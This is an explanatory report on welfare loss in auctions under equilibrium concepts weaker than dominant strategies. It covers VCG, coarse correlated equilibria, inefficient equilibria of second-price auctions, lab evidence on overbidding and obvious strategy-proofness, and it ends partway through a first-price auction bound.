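# The price of anarchy in mechanism design: welfare under equilibria weaker than dominant strategies

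## Dominant strategies, weaker equilibria and how welfare loss is measured

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who have information the rule-writer lacks. An auction house does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and a government selling radio licences does not know what each licence would earn for each telephone company. The rules have to draw out this information from people who may gain by misstating it. The price of anarchy measures how much value can be lost as a result, by comparing the worst equilibrium of self-interested play with the best outcome an all-knowing planner could arrange.

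Some mechanisms avoid the problem because their rules make honesty best for every participant, whatever the others do. Many mechanisms in everyday use lack this property, so predictions of how people will behave in them have to rest on something weaker, usually an equilibrium, in which each person's strategy is good given what the others are doing. Equilibria can waste value. How much they waste compared with the best mechanism that makes honesty the best choice varies a good deal between settings, and in some settings the honest mechanism wastes more.

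### Mechanisms, values and welfare

A mechanism takes a message from each participant, such as a bid, a report or a series of moves, and turns the messages into an allocation and payments. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) sets out the standard model, in which each bidder has a private value for the item. This value is the most she would pay for it, and only she knows it. If she wins, her payoff is her value minus the price she pays. If she loses and pays nothing, her payoff is zero.

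Social welfare is the total value that participants get from the allocation. Payments cancel out because the seller's revenue counts too. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 20 and 30, and bidder 3 wins it for 20. Her payoff is 10, the seller gets 20, and welfare is 30. If she paid 5 instead, her payoff would be 25, the seller would get 5, and welfare would still be 30. If bidder 2 won the item, welfare would be 20 at any price. So prices affect welfare only through their effect on bids.

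### The VCG mechanism

A strategy is dominant if it is best for a participant whatever the others do. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. The central example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which the auctioneer asks participants for their values, picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and charges each participant the loss that her presence imposes on the others.

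If the three bidders above all report honestly, the item goes to bidder 3, whose value of 30 is the highest. Without her, it would go to bidder 2, and the other two bidders would have a total value of 20. With her there, they have none, so she pays the 20 they lose and keeps a payoff of 10. Bidders 1 and 2 pay nothing, because removing either one leaves the others' total value at 30. With one item, VCG is therefore the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

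No bidder gains by lying. Bidder 3 wins and pays 20 with any report above 20, and loses with any report below it. Bidder 2 could win by reporting 35, but she would then pay 30 for something worth 20 to her. Telling the truth is still best when others lie. If bidder 2 reports 28, bidder 3 has to pay 28, but she can't do better by changing her own report.

The same reason applies generally, including to sales of many items. A participant's payoff under VCG is her own value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' reported values for it, minus a term that depends only on the others' reports. She cannot influence the last term, so she wants an allocation that maximises her true value plus the others' reported values. The auctioneer computes such an allocation if she reports truthfully.

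Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy and the resulting allocation maximizes welfare, but for several reasons this does not settle the welfare question.

One problem with VCG is the amount of communication it requires. Every bidder must report a value for each of the 2^m bundles of m different items. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019) note that this means roughly a thousand numbers per bidder for 10 items and a million for 20, and they call VCG "a non-starter in practice".

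Computation is a separate obstacle. Even when each bidder wants one particular bundle and everyone knows which, so that each bidder need only report a single number, finding the best set of winners is NP-hard, and no known method avoids an exponential amount of work in the worst case. The auctioneer can't simply choose an approximately best allocation and keep the VCG payments, because the argument for honesty relies on exact maximisation and can fail without it.

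VCG can also run a deficit. If a seller values her item at 10 and a buyer values it at 30, trade is efficient. The buyer pays 10, the value the seller gives up, and the seller receives 30, the value the buyer gains, so someone else must cover the difference of 20. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that efficient trade between one buyer and one seller generally needs an outside subsidy, whichever mechanism is used.

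Sellers often use other auctions anyway, selling each item separately or charging winners what they bid. To judge how well these auctions do, we first need to predict how people bid in them.

### From dominant strategies to coarse correlated equilibrium

Game theorists have several such predictions, called solution concepts, which differ in how strict a requirement they place on each player's strategy and in how much players must know or believe about each other. A dominant strategy meets the strictest requirement because it is best whatever the others do, so it needs no belief about them. In an ex-post equilibrium, each participant's strategy is best for every combination of the others' values, and the only belief needed is that the others follow their prescribed strategies. The two concepts are equivalent when everybody submits one sealed report of a value, because any report a rival might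 send would be honest for some possible value. They can differ when the mechanism has several rounds. For example, a rival might bid wildly in round two if and only if bidder 1 showed interest in round one. Bidder 1 could then benefit from hiding that interest, although doing so never helps against honest rivals.

In a pure Nash equilibrium, players know each other's values, and each takes a single action that is best given the others' actions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. For values of 10, 20 and 30 again, Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives bids of 10, 20 and 20 as an equilibrium, with the tie going to bidder 3. Bidder 3 would lose the item by bidding less and would pay more for it by bidding more. Bidders 1 and 2 could win only by paying more than 20. But 20 is not a dominant bid for bidder 3, because if the others bid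 5 she should bid just over 5. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, players may randomise independently of one another.

Bidders usually do not know each other's values. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, they know the distributions the values come from, and each player's strategy (now a rule that turns a value into a bid) is best on average over the others' values. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one bids half his value and the other has value v and bids b, for b up to one half, she wins with probability 2b and her expected payoff is 2b(v − b). This is largest at b = v/2, so she should bid half her value too, and it is an equilibrium for both to bid half their values. It is not an ex-post equilibrium, because a bidder with value 0.8 who bids 0.4 and loses to a bid of 0.45 would have done better by bidding 0.46.

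Correlated equilibrium allows the players' actions to depend on each other. For example, a coordinator could draw a list of bids from a known joint distribution and privately tell each bidder which bid to make. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no bidder gains by making a different bid after hearing her recommendation. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, which requires only that no bidder gains by committing to one fixed bid before hearing her recommendation.

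The difference between the two tests can determine who gets the item. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) gives an example of a first-price auction with two bidders, Alice and Bob, who value the item at 1 and 2 and know each other's values.

| Probability | Alice's bid | Bob's bid |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | ε | 0 |
| 2% | 0.1 + ε | 0.1 |
| 3% | 0.5 − ε | 0.5 |
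| 11% | 0.8 − ε | 0.8 |
| 19% | 0.9 − ε | 0.9 |
| 63% | 1 − ε | 1 |

Alice wins in the top two rows and expects about 0.038. Her best fixed bid, just over 0.9, would win 37% of the time at a profit of 0.1 and give her only 0.037. Bob expects 1.016, and a fixed bid of 1 would give him 1. Neither gains by switching to a fixed bid, so the table is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because when Bob is told to bid 0, he knows that Alice is bidding almost nothing and that he could win the item for very little. Welfare is 98% of the best possible because Alice, who values the item less, wins 4% of the time.

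These concepts are nested. When values are known, every dominant-strategy equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium, every pure Nash equilibrium is a mixed one without randomising, every mixed Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with independent recommendations, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. When values are private, the order runs from dominant strategies through ex-post and Bayes-Nash equilibrium to the Bayesian versions of correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. Known values are the special case of private values in which each value distribution has a single point.

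Moving to a wider equilibrium concept can lower a worst-case guarantee but never raise it, because the wider set still contains every equilibrium in the narrower one. For a first-price auction of one item with known values, Feldman and colleagues show that all Nash and correlated equilibria reach full welfare. Coarse equilibria can fall to 81% of full welfare even if nobody bids above her value, and to 63% if bidders may do so.

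Wider sets of equilibria are useful to study because finding a Nash equilibrium is typically a hard computational problem, so it is doubtful that bidders will find one, whereas simple learning procedures lead to correlated or coarse equilibria. A guarantee for all coarse equilibria is usually lower, though not always, but it requires much weaker assumptions about the bidders. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) proves that, for games satisfying a condition called smoothness, a guarantee for pure Nash equilibria with known values carries over without loss to every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, as long as the players' values are independent. It also shows that no such general result holds for correlated values.

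### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Fix a mechanism and a solution concept. Let F be a distribution of the participants' values, and let Q(F) be the set of equilibria when values come from F. Then

price of anarchy = min over F, min over s in Q(F), of E[welfare under s] / E[best possible welfare]

price of stability = min over F, max over s in Q(F), of E[welfare under s] / E[best possible welfare]

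where E is the average over values and over any randomness in play. (Strictly, the minimum should be an infimum and the maximum a supremum, since the extreme case may only be approached.) Both formulas take the worst distribution and, where it varies, the worst number of bidders. They differ only in which equilibrium they pick once the distribution is in place: the worst for the price of anarchy, the best for the price of stability. A price of stability below 1 therefore means that for some distribution even the best equilibrium wastes value.

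The ratio divides average equilibrium welfare by average optimal welfare, which is different from averaging the ratios in each case. Suppose that in half of all cases the best welfare is 100 and the equilibrium reaches 100, and in the other half the best is 2 and the equilibrium reaches 1. The average ratio is 75%, but the ratio of averages is 101/102, about 99%, because the 50% loss occurs where little welfare is at stake.

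Broadening the solution concept can make the worst equilibrium worse and the best one better, which widens the gap between the price of anarchy and the price of stability. Jin and Lu (2022) prove in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* that once correlated play counts as an equilibrium, a first-price auction of one item always has a fully efficient equilibrium. This is useful to someone who can choose the equilibrium, for instance by writing the software that bids for people. Without such control, the price of anarchy is the relevant measure. When it equals the price of stability, the welfare guarantee is the same whichever equilibrium the players reach.

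The formula does not cover distributions that admit no equilibrium. In first-price auctions, an equilibrium can fail to exist when the tie-breaking rule does not suit the distribution of values. Jin and Lu close this gap for first-price auctions with independent values by showing that an approximate equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating, always exists with the same welfare guarantee.

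The ratio came to auctions from computer science, where researchers already commonly judged an algorithm by the fraction of the optimum it reaches on its worst input. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou applied the same measure to equilibria in *Worst-Case Equilibria* (1999), a study of users who choose selfishly among parallel network links. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in 2002 that when delay on each road grows linearly with traffic, selfish drivers spend at most 4/3 of the minimum total time. Hartline lists work by George Christodoulou, Annamária Kovács and Michael Schapira in 2008 and by Allan Borodin and Brendan Lucier in 2010 among the early analyses of auctions. Roughgarden noticed in 2009 that many of the proofs followed one template, which became known as smoothness. Such a proof picks one good deviation for each player, uses the fact that nobody gains by deviating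 in equilibrium, and adds up the resulting inequalities. Vasilis Syrgkanis and Tardos adapted the template to auctions in 2013.

Papers define the price of anarchy in two ways. Computer scientists often divide optimal welfare by equilibrium welfare, so the price of anarchy is at least 1 and larger values are worse. Others divide equilibrium welfare by optimal welfare and get a fraction between 0 and 1. A guarantee of 1/2 in the second convention is a price of anarchy of 2 in the first, and a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, becomes about 1.58. *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (2012) treats the two as equivalent and prefers the fraction because taking the optimum as 100% comes more naturally. This report also uses the fraction.

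### Why a ratio, and where zero lies

One could measure the loss in other ways. A designer might look for the mechanism with the highest guaranteed performance in money, or for the one with the smallest regret, which is the largest amount by which it can fall short of the optimum. These criteria lead to different mechanisms. Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2025), in *Scale-robust Auctions*, compare them on a pricing problem that Hartline works through in full. A seller has one item and one buyer, whose value lies somewhere between $1 and $h, and she may pick her price at random. The objective here is revenue, but the lesson about criteria carries over to welfare. With h set to 100, the three criteria give this:

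| The seller picks her prices for | Guaranteed revenue | Guaranteed share of the best revenue | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest guaranteed revenue | $1 | 1% | $99 |
| the highest guaranteed share | $0.18 | 18% | $82 |
| the smallest regret | $0 | 0% | $37 |

A seller who wants the highest guaranteed revenue charges $1, which sells even to the buyer with the lowest value but forgoes $99 if the buyer's value is $100. To minimise regret, she charges only prices of about $37 and up, and earns nothing from buyers with lower values. To guarantee the largest share of the buyer's value, she charges $1 with probability ρ = 1/(1 + ln h), here about 0.18, and otherwise draws a price p with density ρ/p. She then earns ρ + ρ(v − 1) = ρv on average from a buyer with value v, which is about 18% of the buyer's value for every v in the range.

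The main argument for the ratio is that it doesn't depend on scale. If every value in an auction is multiplied by a thousand, the equilibrium bids and the welfare loss also grow a thousandfold. Over all possible distributions, any mechanism that ever loses welfare therefore has unlimited regret, and no mechanism can guarantee a positive amount of welfare in dollars, because the values may be tiny. Only the ratio remains informative. Hartline adds that marketplaces and estate agents charge a percentage, so a seller deciding whether to use one already thinks of its cost as a proportion.

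The ratio is still not the right measure for every purpose. *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (2019) describes two mechanisms. Mechanism A guarantees $10 on each item but only 25% of the optimal revenue, while mechanism B guarantees 50% of the optimal revenue but only $5 on each item. A seller with rent to pay might well choose A. The $10 guarantee is of little use to someone writing rules for selling items as different in value as postcards and oil fields.

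A guarantee of 63% describes the worst case, so it does not mean that 37% of the value will be lost. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen complain that researchers take these percentages too literally. A mechanism with a guarantee of 50% might reach 90% on typical inputs. Often nobody could implement the full optimum, so the choice is between imperfect mechanisms.

A deeper objection is that the ratio depends on where each person's utility is set to zero. Adding a constant to someone's payoff in every outcome doesn't change her behavior, but it does change the ratio. In the earlier example with values 10, 20 and 30, if bidder 2 wins by mistake, welfare is 20 out of 30, or 67%. If each bidder also receives 100 regardless of the outcome, the ratio becomes 320 out of 330, or 97%. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, conclude that the lack of a natural zero is a real problem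 for theorems of this kind, and they propose a measure that doesn't need one. They take the Pareto frontier, the outcomes in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, and rescale each person's utility so that her worst outcome there counts as 0 and her best as 1. The inefficiency of an outcome is the difference between the highest attainable average rescaled utility and the average in that outcome. It is the only measure, up to the choice of unit, that satisfies their six axioms.

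Hartline replies that the applications do have a natural zero, the status quo in which nobody gets the item, the seller earns nothing, or no trade takes place. This seems a fair answer for auctions, where a bidder who wins nothing and pays nothing naturally has a payoff of zero. It is less decisive when the status quo can be valued in two ways. Suppose a seller values her item at 90, a buyer values it at 100, and they fail to trade. The outcome achieves 90% of the optimum if welfare includes the seller's value for her own item, but 0% if welfare is the gain from trade. Both measures are legitimate, so a price of anarchy for a market means little unless the reader knows which one it uses. When goods such as school places are allocated without money, which is the case Gonczarowski and Segev have most in mind, there is not even a common unit for adding up people's values.

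### The revelation principle

The revelation principle holds that for any mechanism with a good equilibrium, there is another in which people report their values and reporting honestly is an equilibrium that gives the same outcome. In the proof, the designer collects the reports and does for each person what they would have done in the original equilibrium. For example, in a first-price auction with two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bidder would bid half her value, so the designer asks for values and enters half of each as the bid. A bidder has no reason to lie, because the designer already lowers her bid as much as she would have.

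The revelation principle preserves the original mechanism's solution concept. If the original mechanism has only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the principle guarantees only that honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, not a dominant strategy.

The construction also needs a designer who knows the distribution of values well enough to simulate the equilibrium. Halving each value gives the equilibrium bid for two bidders with uniform values, but with n such bidders the bid is (n − 1)/n of the value, and it differs again for other distributions. A designer who must fix one set of rules for all distributions cannot do the simulation, while bidders who know their own market can still bid well in an ordinary auction. Mechanisms that do not ask for values may then do strictly better than any that do, a difference that Hartline calls the revelation gap. In principle the designer could ask the bidders to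 report the distribution and check their answers against each other. Theorems show that such schemes can work, but Hartline takes them as a sign that the model allows too much, which seems right for anyone running an actual market.

A mechanism that simulates a good equilibrium of another mechanism has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, but it may also have bad equilibria in which some participants are dishonest. Even the second-price auction, where honesty is a dominant strategy, has Nash equilibria in which the bidder with the lowest value wins.

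## The second-price auction: a dominant strategy alongside inefficient equilibria

### Why bidding one's value is dominant

In a sealed second-price auction, take a bidder with value v and let p be the highest bid among her rivals. Her own bid decides whether she wins, but if she wins she pays p, whatever she bid. She therefore gets either v − p or nothing, and a bid of v always gives her the better of the two:

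- If p is below v, a bid of v wins and earns v − p. Any other bid either wins at the same price or loses and earns nothing.
- If p is above v, a bid of v loses and earns nothing. Any other bid either loses too or wins at a price above her value.
- If p equals v, she earns nothing whether she wins or loses.

Every other bid b also does strictly worse for some p, namely any p between b and v, so truthful bidding weakly dominates every alternative. The dominance is only weak because many bids do equally well against any particular p, and the inefficient equilibria come from the bidder's indifference among them. For example, a bidder with value 10 who faces a rival bid of 4 earns 6 by bidding 5, 10 or 1,000.

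### An equilibrium that wastes nearly all the value

Suppose Alice values the item at 0.01 and Bob values it at 1, and each knows the other's value. Alice bids 2 and Bob bids 0. Alice wins, pays 0 and earns 0.01. No other bid could earn her more, since the price is already 0. Bob earns nothing, but to win he would have to bid more than 2 and pay 2 for an item he values at 1. Neither gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and its welfare is 1% of the optimum. This ratio approaches 0 as Alice's value does, so the price of anarchy of the second-price auction over all Nash equilibria is 0. The price of stability is 1, because truthful bidding is also an equilibrium and gives the item to Bob.

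The construction works for any number of bidders and any winner, with the winner bidding more than anybody's value and all the others bidding 0. It also works when bidders don't know each other's values. If all values lie between 0 and 1, it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for Alice to bid 2 and the others to bid 0, whatever their values. With two bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Alice's value averages 1/2 and the higher of the two values averages 2/3, so this equilibrium achieves 75% of the best expected welfare. Other distributions can bring the figure arbitrarily close to 0.

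A dominant-strategy guarantee covers only the equilibrium in which everybody follows the dominant strategy, while a price-of-anarchy guarantee covers every equilibrium. Lucier and Borodin (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions*, use the second-price auction to illustrate that a truthful mechanism may lose its welfare guarantee at some of its Nash equilibria, even though truthfulness is the stronger solution concept. Conversely, the first-price auction has no dominant strategy, but all of its Nash equilibria are efficient when values are known.

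### Ruling out overbidding

The usual fix is to assume that bidders do not bid above their values. For a single item, the strict form of this assumption, that nobody ever does so, guarantees full welfare in equilibrium. Suppose a bidder with value 0.6 sometimes wins while Bob, with value 1, loses. The winning bid is then at most 0.6. Always bidding 1 would never hurt Bob, and in these cases it would win him the item at a profit of at least 0.4. His strategy is therefore not a best reply, so this is not an equilibrium.

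Some papers assume only that a bidder's winning bids do not exceed her value on average. This assumption is easier to defend because it allows occasional mistakes, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose Alice's value is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, and she always bids 1. Bob's value is 1 and he bids 0. Alice always wins, and her bid and her value both average 1, so she meets the condition. Bob gains nothing by outbidding her, since he would pay 1 for an item worth 1 to him. Equilibrium welfare averages 1, while the best allocation would average 1.99, because Bob should get the item in the 99% of cases where Alice's value is 0.

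Under the averaged assumption, equilibrium welfare is also at least half the best possible welfare. The bidder with the highest value could bid truthfully and earn at least that value minus the highest bid. Nobody gains by deviating in equilibrium, so on average the bidders' total payoff is at least the best possible welfare minus the highest bid. The highest bid is the winner's, and by that assumption it averages no more than the winner's value, which is the equilibrium welfare. The bidders' total payoff cannot exceed equilibrium welfare either, so twice the equilibrium welfare is at least the best possible welfare.

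When bidders want bundles, the strict assumption has to cover each bundle, so Lucier and Borodin assume that nobody bids more than her value for any set of items. They study auctions that choose winners with a greedy algorithm, which accepts attractive bids one after another and never reverses a choice, and that charge each winner her critical bid. If the algorithm always achieves at least 1/c of the best possible welfare when bids are honest, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium achieves at least 1/(c + 1) of it. When winners pay their own bids, Lucier and Borodin's guarantee does not need this assumption, because a winner who bids above her value loses money.

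A third version assumes that bidders avoid weakly dominated strategies. In the single-item auction, this leaves only truthful bidding, which rules out the inefficient equilibria. In other settings, such as several second-price auctions run simultaneously, bidders may have no dominant strategy. Lucier and Borodin show that a slight change to their critical-bid mechanism makes this assumption sufficient there too.

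The case for assuming that people don't overbid is that a bid of 2 can never do better for Alice than a bid of 0.01, and it does worse whenever Bob bids something in between. If Bob bids 0.5 by mistake, Alice pays 0.5 for an item worth almost nothing to her. The case against it is that in equilibrium she pays nothing for her overbid, so she never takes a loss that would teach her to stop, and Bob has no experience that would teach him to raise his bid. An overbid can also serve a purpose outside the model, such as keeping a rival away from later auctions, and automated bidders with spending targets may have reason to bid above value on a particular item. The assumption is a claim about behavior that experiments can test.

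### What people bid in the laboratory

Experimenters can set each subject's value for an item by promising to pay that amount for it, so they can measure exactly how far each bid departs from the value. Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, ran such auctions with values that tended to be high or low together. In second-price auctions, prices stayed above what the dominant strategy predicts. In the English auction, where the price rises in the open until one bidder is left, subjects settled on the dominant strategy after a few rounds of overbidding.

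Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, removed the link between values. Their subjects were business and economics students at the University of Houston, bidding for items with independent values between $0 and $28.30. After each round they saw every bid beside the value of the person who made it. Counting a bid within five cents of the value as truthful, the results were:

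| Bidders in the auction | Below value | Truthful | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 32.5% | 57.9% |

Only 2 of 21 subjects ended a session with five or more truthful bids in a row. Earlier experiments had reported that bids converge to values, but Kagel and Levin point out that those experiments forbade bids above value, which in effect imposed the no-overbidding assumption.

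Overbidding lasts because bidders get weak feedback. With five bidders, winners lost money only about 25% of the time, and a given bidder lost money in only about 5% of rounds. Most of the time an overbid either changed nothing or seemed to help. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016) proposes that bidders understand that a higher bid brings both gains and losses, but overestimate the extra chance of winning or underestimate the losses.

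These results contradict the no-overbidding assumption if it is taken literally, but the bidding they show looks nothing like the equilibrium with Alice and Bob. Kagel and Levin find that the excess over value is close to a fixed markup, a little over $1 on average, and does not depend on the bidder's value. If everybody added the same markup, the bidder with the highest value would still win and welfare would not fall, though the seller would earn more. Welfare falls only when markups differ enough for a bidder with a lower value to win, and the loss is then at most the difference between that bidder's markup and the markup of the bidder with the highest value. When all bids are within $1 of values, the loss is at most $2. A price of anarchy of 0 is correct as a worst case over equilibria but a poor prediction of welfare in these auctions.

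### Obvious strategy-proofness

A bidder who plans to quit an English auction at her value is in nearly the same position as one who bids that value in a sealed second-price auction. In both, she wins if every rival quits or bids below her value, and she pays the highest of those prices. Standard theory predicts the same behavior in both auctions, but bidders in experiments behave differently in the two. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li 2017) offers an explanation based on a requirement stronger than dominance.

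Ordinary dominance compares how two strategies do against the same behavior by rivals, for each way the rivals might behave. A strategy is instead obviously dominant if, at every point where a deviation would first depart from it, the best possible outcome of deviating is no better than the worst possible outcome of staying with it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

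In an auction where the price rises on a clock, a bidder who values the item at $10 never has to reason about what her rivals will do. At $7, quitting earns her nothing, and staying in with the plan to quit at $10 earns nothing at worst. Past $10, quitting earns nothing, and staying in earns nothing at best. In the sealed auction, she has to choose a single bid in advance, say $10 or $11. A bid of $11 might win at $3, for a profit of $7, while a bid of $10 might lose. Because the best outcome from bidding $11 is better than the worst outcome from bidding $10, truthful bidding is dominant but not obviously dominant. To see that it is dominant, she has to notice that whenever $11 would win at $3, $10 would too. Li proves that the obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that a person unable to reason case by case in this way could recognise as dominant.

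A second interpretation of obvious strategy-proofness concerns trust. A bidder in a sealed second-price auction must trust the auctioneer to charge the second-highest bid and not to invent a rival bid. Li shows that a rule is obviously strategy-proof exactly when an auctioneer can carry it out by making each participant only promises that the participant could tell were broken.

The ascending auction also has bad equilibria. If Alice intends to stay in until the price reaches 2 and Bob quits at once, Alice gets the item for almost nothing and Bob cannot profit by staying. The worst Nash equilibrium is as inefficient as before, but the format may change how often people reach the good equilibrium.

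To test this, Li recruited 144 subjects at Ohio State University and put them in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten of the ascending clock auction, in which bidders could see how many rivals remained. Each subject's value was the sum of an amount common to the group, between $10 and $110, and a private amount between $0 and $20. Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3 and pay that extra amount. Li added the variant in case people do better with clock auctions only because they have seen similar ones before. The table gives the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is how far the price was from the one truthful bidding would produce.

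| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With random extra amount | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With random extra amount | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

In the standard format, clock auctions were 31 percentage points more likely to end within $2 of the predicted price. For scale, the winner's expected profit under truthful bidding was only about $4.

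These price errors translate only loosely into lost welfare. In this design the highest of the four values averages $76 and a randomly chosen bidder's value averages $70, so even allocating the item at random would achieve 92% of the maximum welfare. The experiment is good evidence about whether people recognise a dominant strategy, but weak evidence about how much their mistakes reduce welfare.

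The pattern also appeared without money bids. In a serial dictatorship, participants take prizes in order of priority. When subjects submitted ranked lists in advance, 36% of games ended in an outcome other than the dominant-strategy one. When they instead took turns picking from the remaining prizes, a format that is obviously strategy-proof, 7% did. In a single round with stakes twelve times as high, the rates were 40% and 8%.

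### Is it obviousness that helps?

*On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* calls obvious strategy-proofness a "gold standard" for strategic simplicity, but newer experiments suggest that much of the clock auction's advantage has other causes.

 

In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, Zhang (2026) reviews this evidence. The most informative experiment is a 2022 replication of Li's auctions by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, who added formats between the two originals. In one, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock that dropped each bidder at the price she had submitted. This format has the same rules as the sealed auction, so truthful bidding is not obviously dominant, yet it closed about half of the gap in errors between the sealed auction and the clock. Letting subjects bid live on the clock makes truthful bidding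 obviously dominant, but this closed a further 12% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Showing live bidders when their rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40%, although with private values this information should not matter to them.

Zhang suggests that the clock helps by leading people to compare neighbouring bids. A bidder who values the item at $10 and is choosing between bids of $11 and $12 need only consider the case where the highest rival bid falls between them, and there the higher bid wins at a loss. Repeating the comparison leads her down to her value. In a clock auction she faces this comparison at every price, whereas in a sealed-bid auction she submits a single number. The clock may also help simply because watching it resolve one's own bid is good feedback, and Zhang concedes that the replication cannot separate the two explanations.

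Explaining the rule in words seems to have less effect. In a 2023 experiment, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas told bidders that their rivals' bids set a price and that their own bid decided only whether they bought at that price. The explanation did not change how they bid.

Results outside auctions are mixed. In a 2024 experiment on serial dictatorship by Bó and Hakimov, the rate of truthful play was 72% when subjects submitted ranked lists, 75% when they picked one object at a time but could have a pick rejected, and 98% in the obviously strategy-proof version, where picks were final. Subjects received no better objects in the third version than in the second, so the extra mistakes in the second were mostly harmless. In a 2026 experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez on rationing a good, an obviously strategy-proof procedure reached the intended outcome no more often than asking people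 directly. They attribute this to small mistakes accumulating over several moves.

The definition also classifies some hard games as simple. If White has a winning strategy in chess, for example, that strategy is obviously dominant because its worst outcome is a win. Obvious strategy-proofness removes the need to reason about what others might do, but finding the right move can still be difficult.

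For one item, a designer can have this stronger property without giving up any welfare. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that the ascending auction is both obviously strategy-proof and efficient, and that sealed second-price auctions are rare in practice while ascending ones are common. Li cites a proof that, with several items, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism always reaches the best welfare, even when each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items in it. But if the items are substitutes and the bidders' values are independent, there is always an obviously strategy-proof mechanism that secures at least half of the best expected welfare.

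## The first-price auction of a single item

In a first-price auction, a bidder profits only if she bids less than her value. Auction theorists call this shading, and how much she shades depends on what she expects her rivals to bid. Shading alone does not reduce welfare, because the winner's payment is the seller's revenue and the two cancel. Welfare falls only when bidders shade by different amounts and the highest bidder does not have the highest value.

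### Equal and unequal bidders

In the earlier example, two bidders have independent values uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each bids half their value. The bidder with the higher value always wins, so the auction achieves full welfare. The same is true for any number of bidders whose values are drawn independently from one common distribution, because the auction then has a single equilibrium, in which the bidder with the highest value wins.

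Now suppose Alice's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 2. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium. Alice with value a and Bob with value c bid

Alice: (4/3a) · (1 − √(1 − 3a²/4))

Bob: (4/3c) · (√(1 + 3c²/4) − 1)

Both bids run from 0 to 2/3. The formulas are simpler in reverse, as the value that leads each of them to bid b:

A(b) = 8b/(4 + 3b²) for Alice, C(b) = 8b/(4 − 3b²) for Bob.

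We check Alice's side. Bob bids below b with probability C(b)/2 = 4b/(4 − 3b²), so Alice chooses b to maximise (a − b) · 4b/(4 − 3b²). Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 8b/(4 + 3b²). The same calculation works for Bob.

Bob shades more than Alice because his rival is usually weaker than he is, so he makes any given bid above zero only at a higher value than she does. If Alice's value is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.9, she bids 0.465 and he bids 0.397, so she wins although he values the item more. The worst mistakes occur near the top of the range. If Alice's value is 1, she bids 2/3. Bob bids that much only if his value is 2, so she beats him even when he values the item at 1.9.

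Such mistakes are rare. Alice has the higher value in 1/4 of auctions and wins 1/3 of them, and Bob never wins with the lower value, so the wrong bidder wins in 1/12 of auctions. The best possible welfare is 13/12, because half the time Bob's value is above 1 and averages 3/2, and otherwise the higher of two values between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. In equilibrium, Alice's bid of b wins with probability C(b)/2 and Bob's wins with probability A(b). Average welfare is therefore

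½ ∫ A·C·(A′ + C′) db, for b from 0 to 2/3,

which is about 1.063, or 98.1% of the best possible.

### A guarantee that needs no equilibrium formula

Few equilibria of the first-price auction are this easy to write down. Vickrey found in 1961 that first-price auctions can be inefficient, but economists did not solve the general case of two bidders with values uniformly distributed over different ranges until 2012. For most distributions, nobody has a formula for the equilibrium. Price-of-anarchy proofs don't need one because they use only the fact that no bidder gains by changing her bid.

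Let p be the winning bid, and therefore the price, in any equilibrium. Suppose a bidder with value v bids v/2 instead, while the others bid as before. If she wins, she earns v/2, which is at least v/2 − p. If she loses, some rival has bid at least v/2, so p is at least v/2, and her payoff of 0 is also at least v/2 − p. Bidding v/2 therefore earns her at least v/2 − p, and never less than 0.

Apply the first bound to the bidder with the highest value and the second to everyone else. Adding these up over all the bidders, each switching alone, gives

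total payoff from switching ≥ ½ · (highest value) − p.

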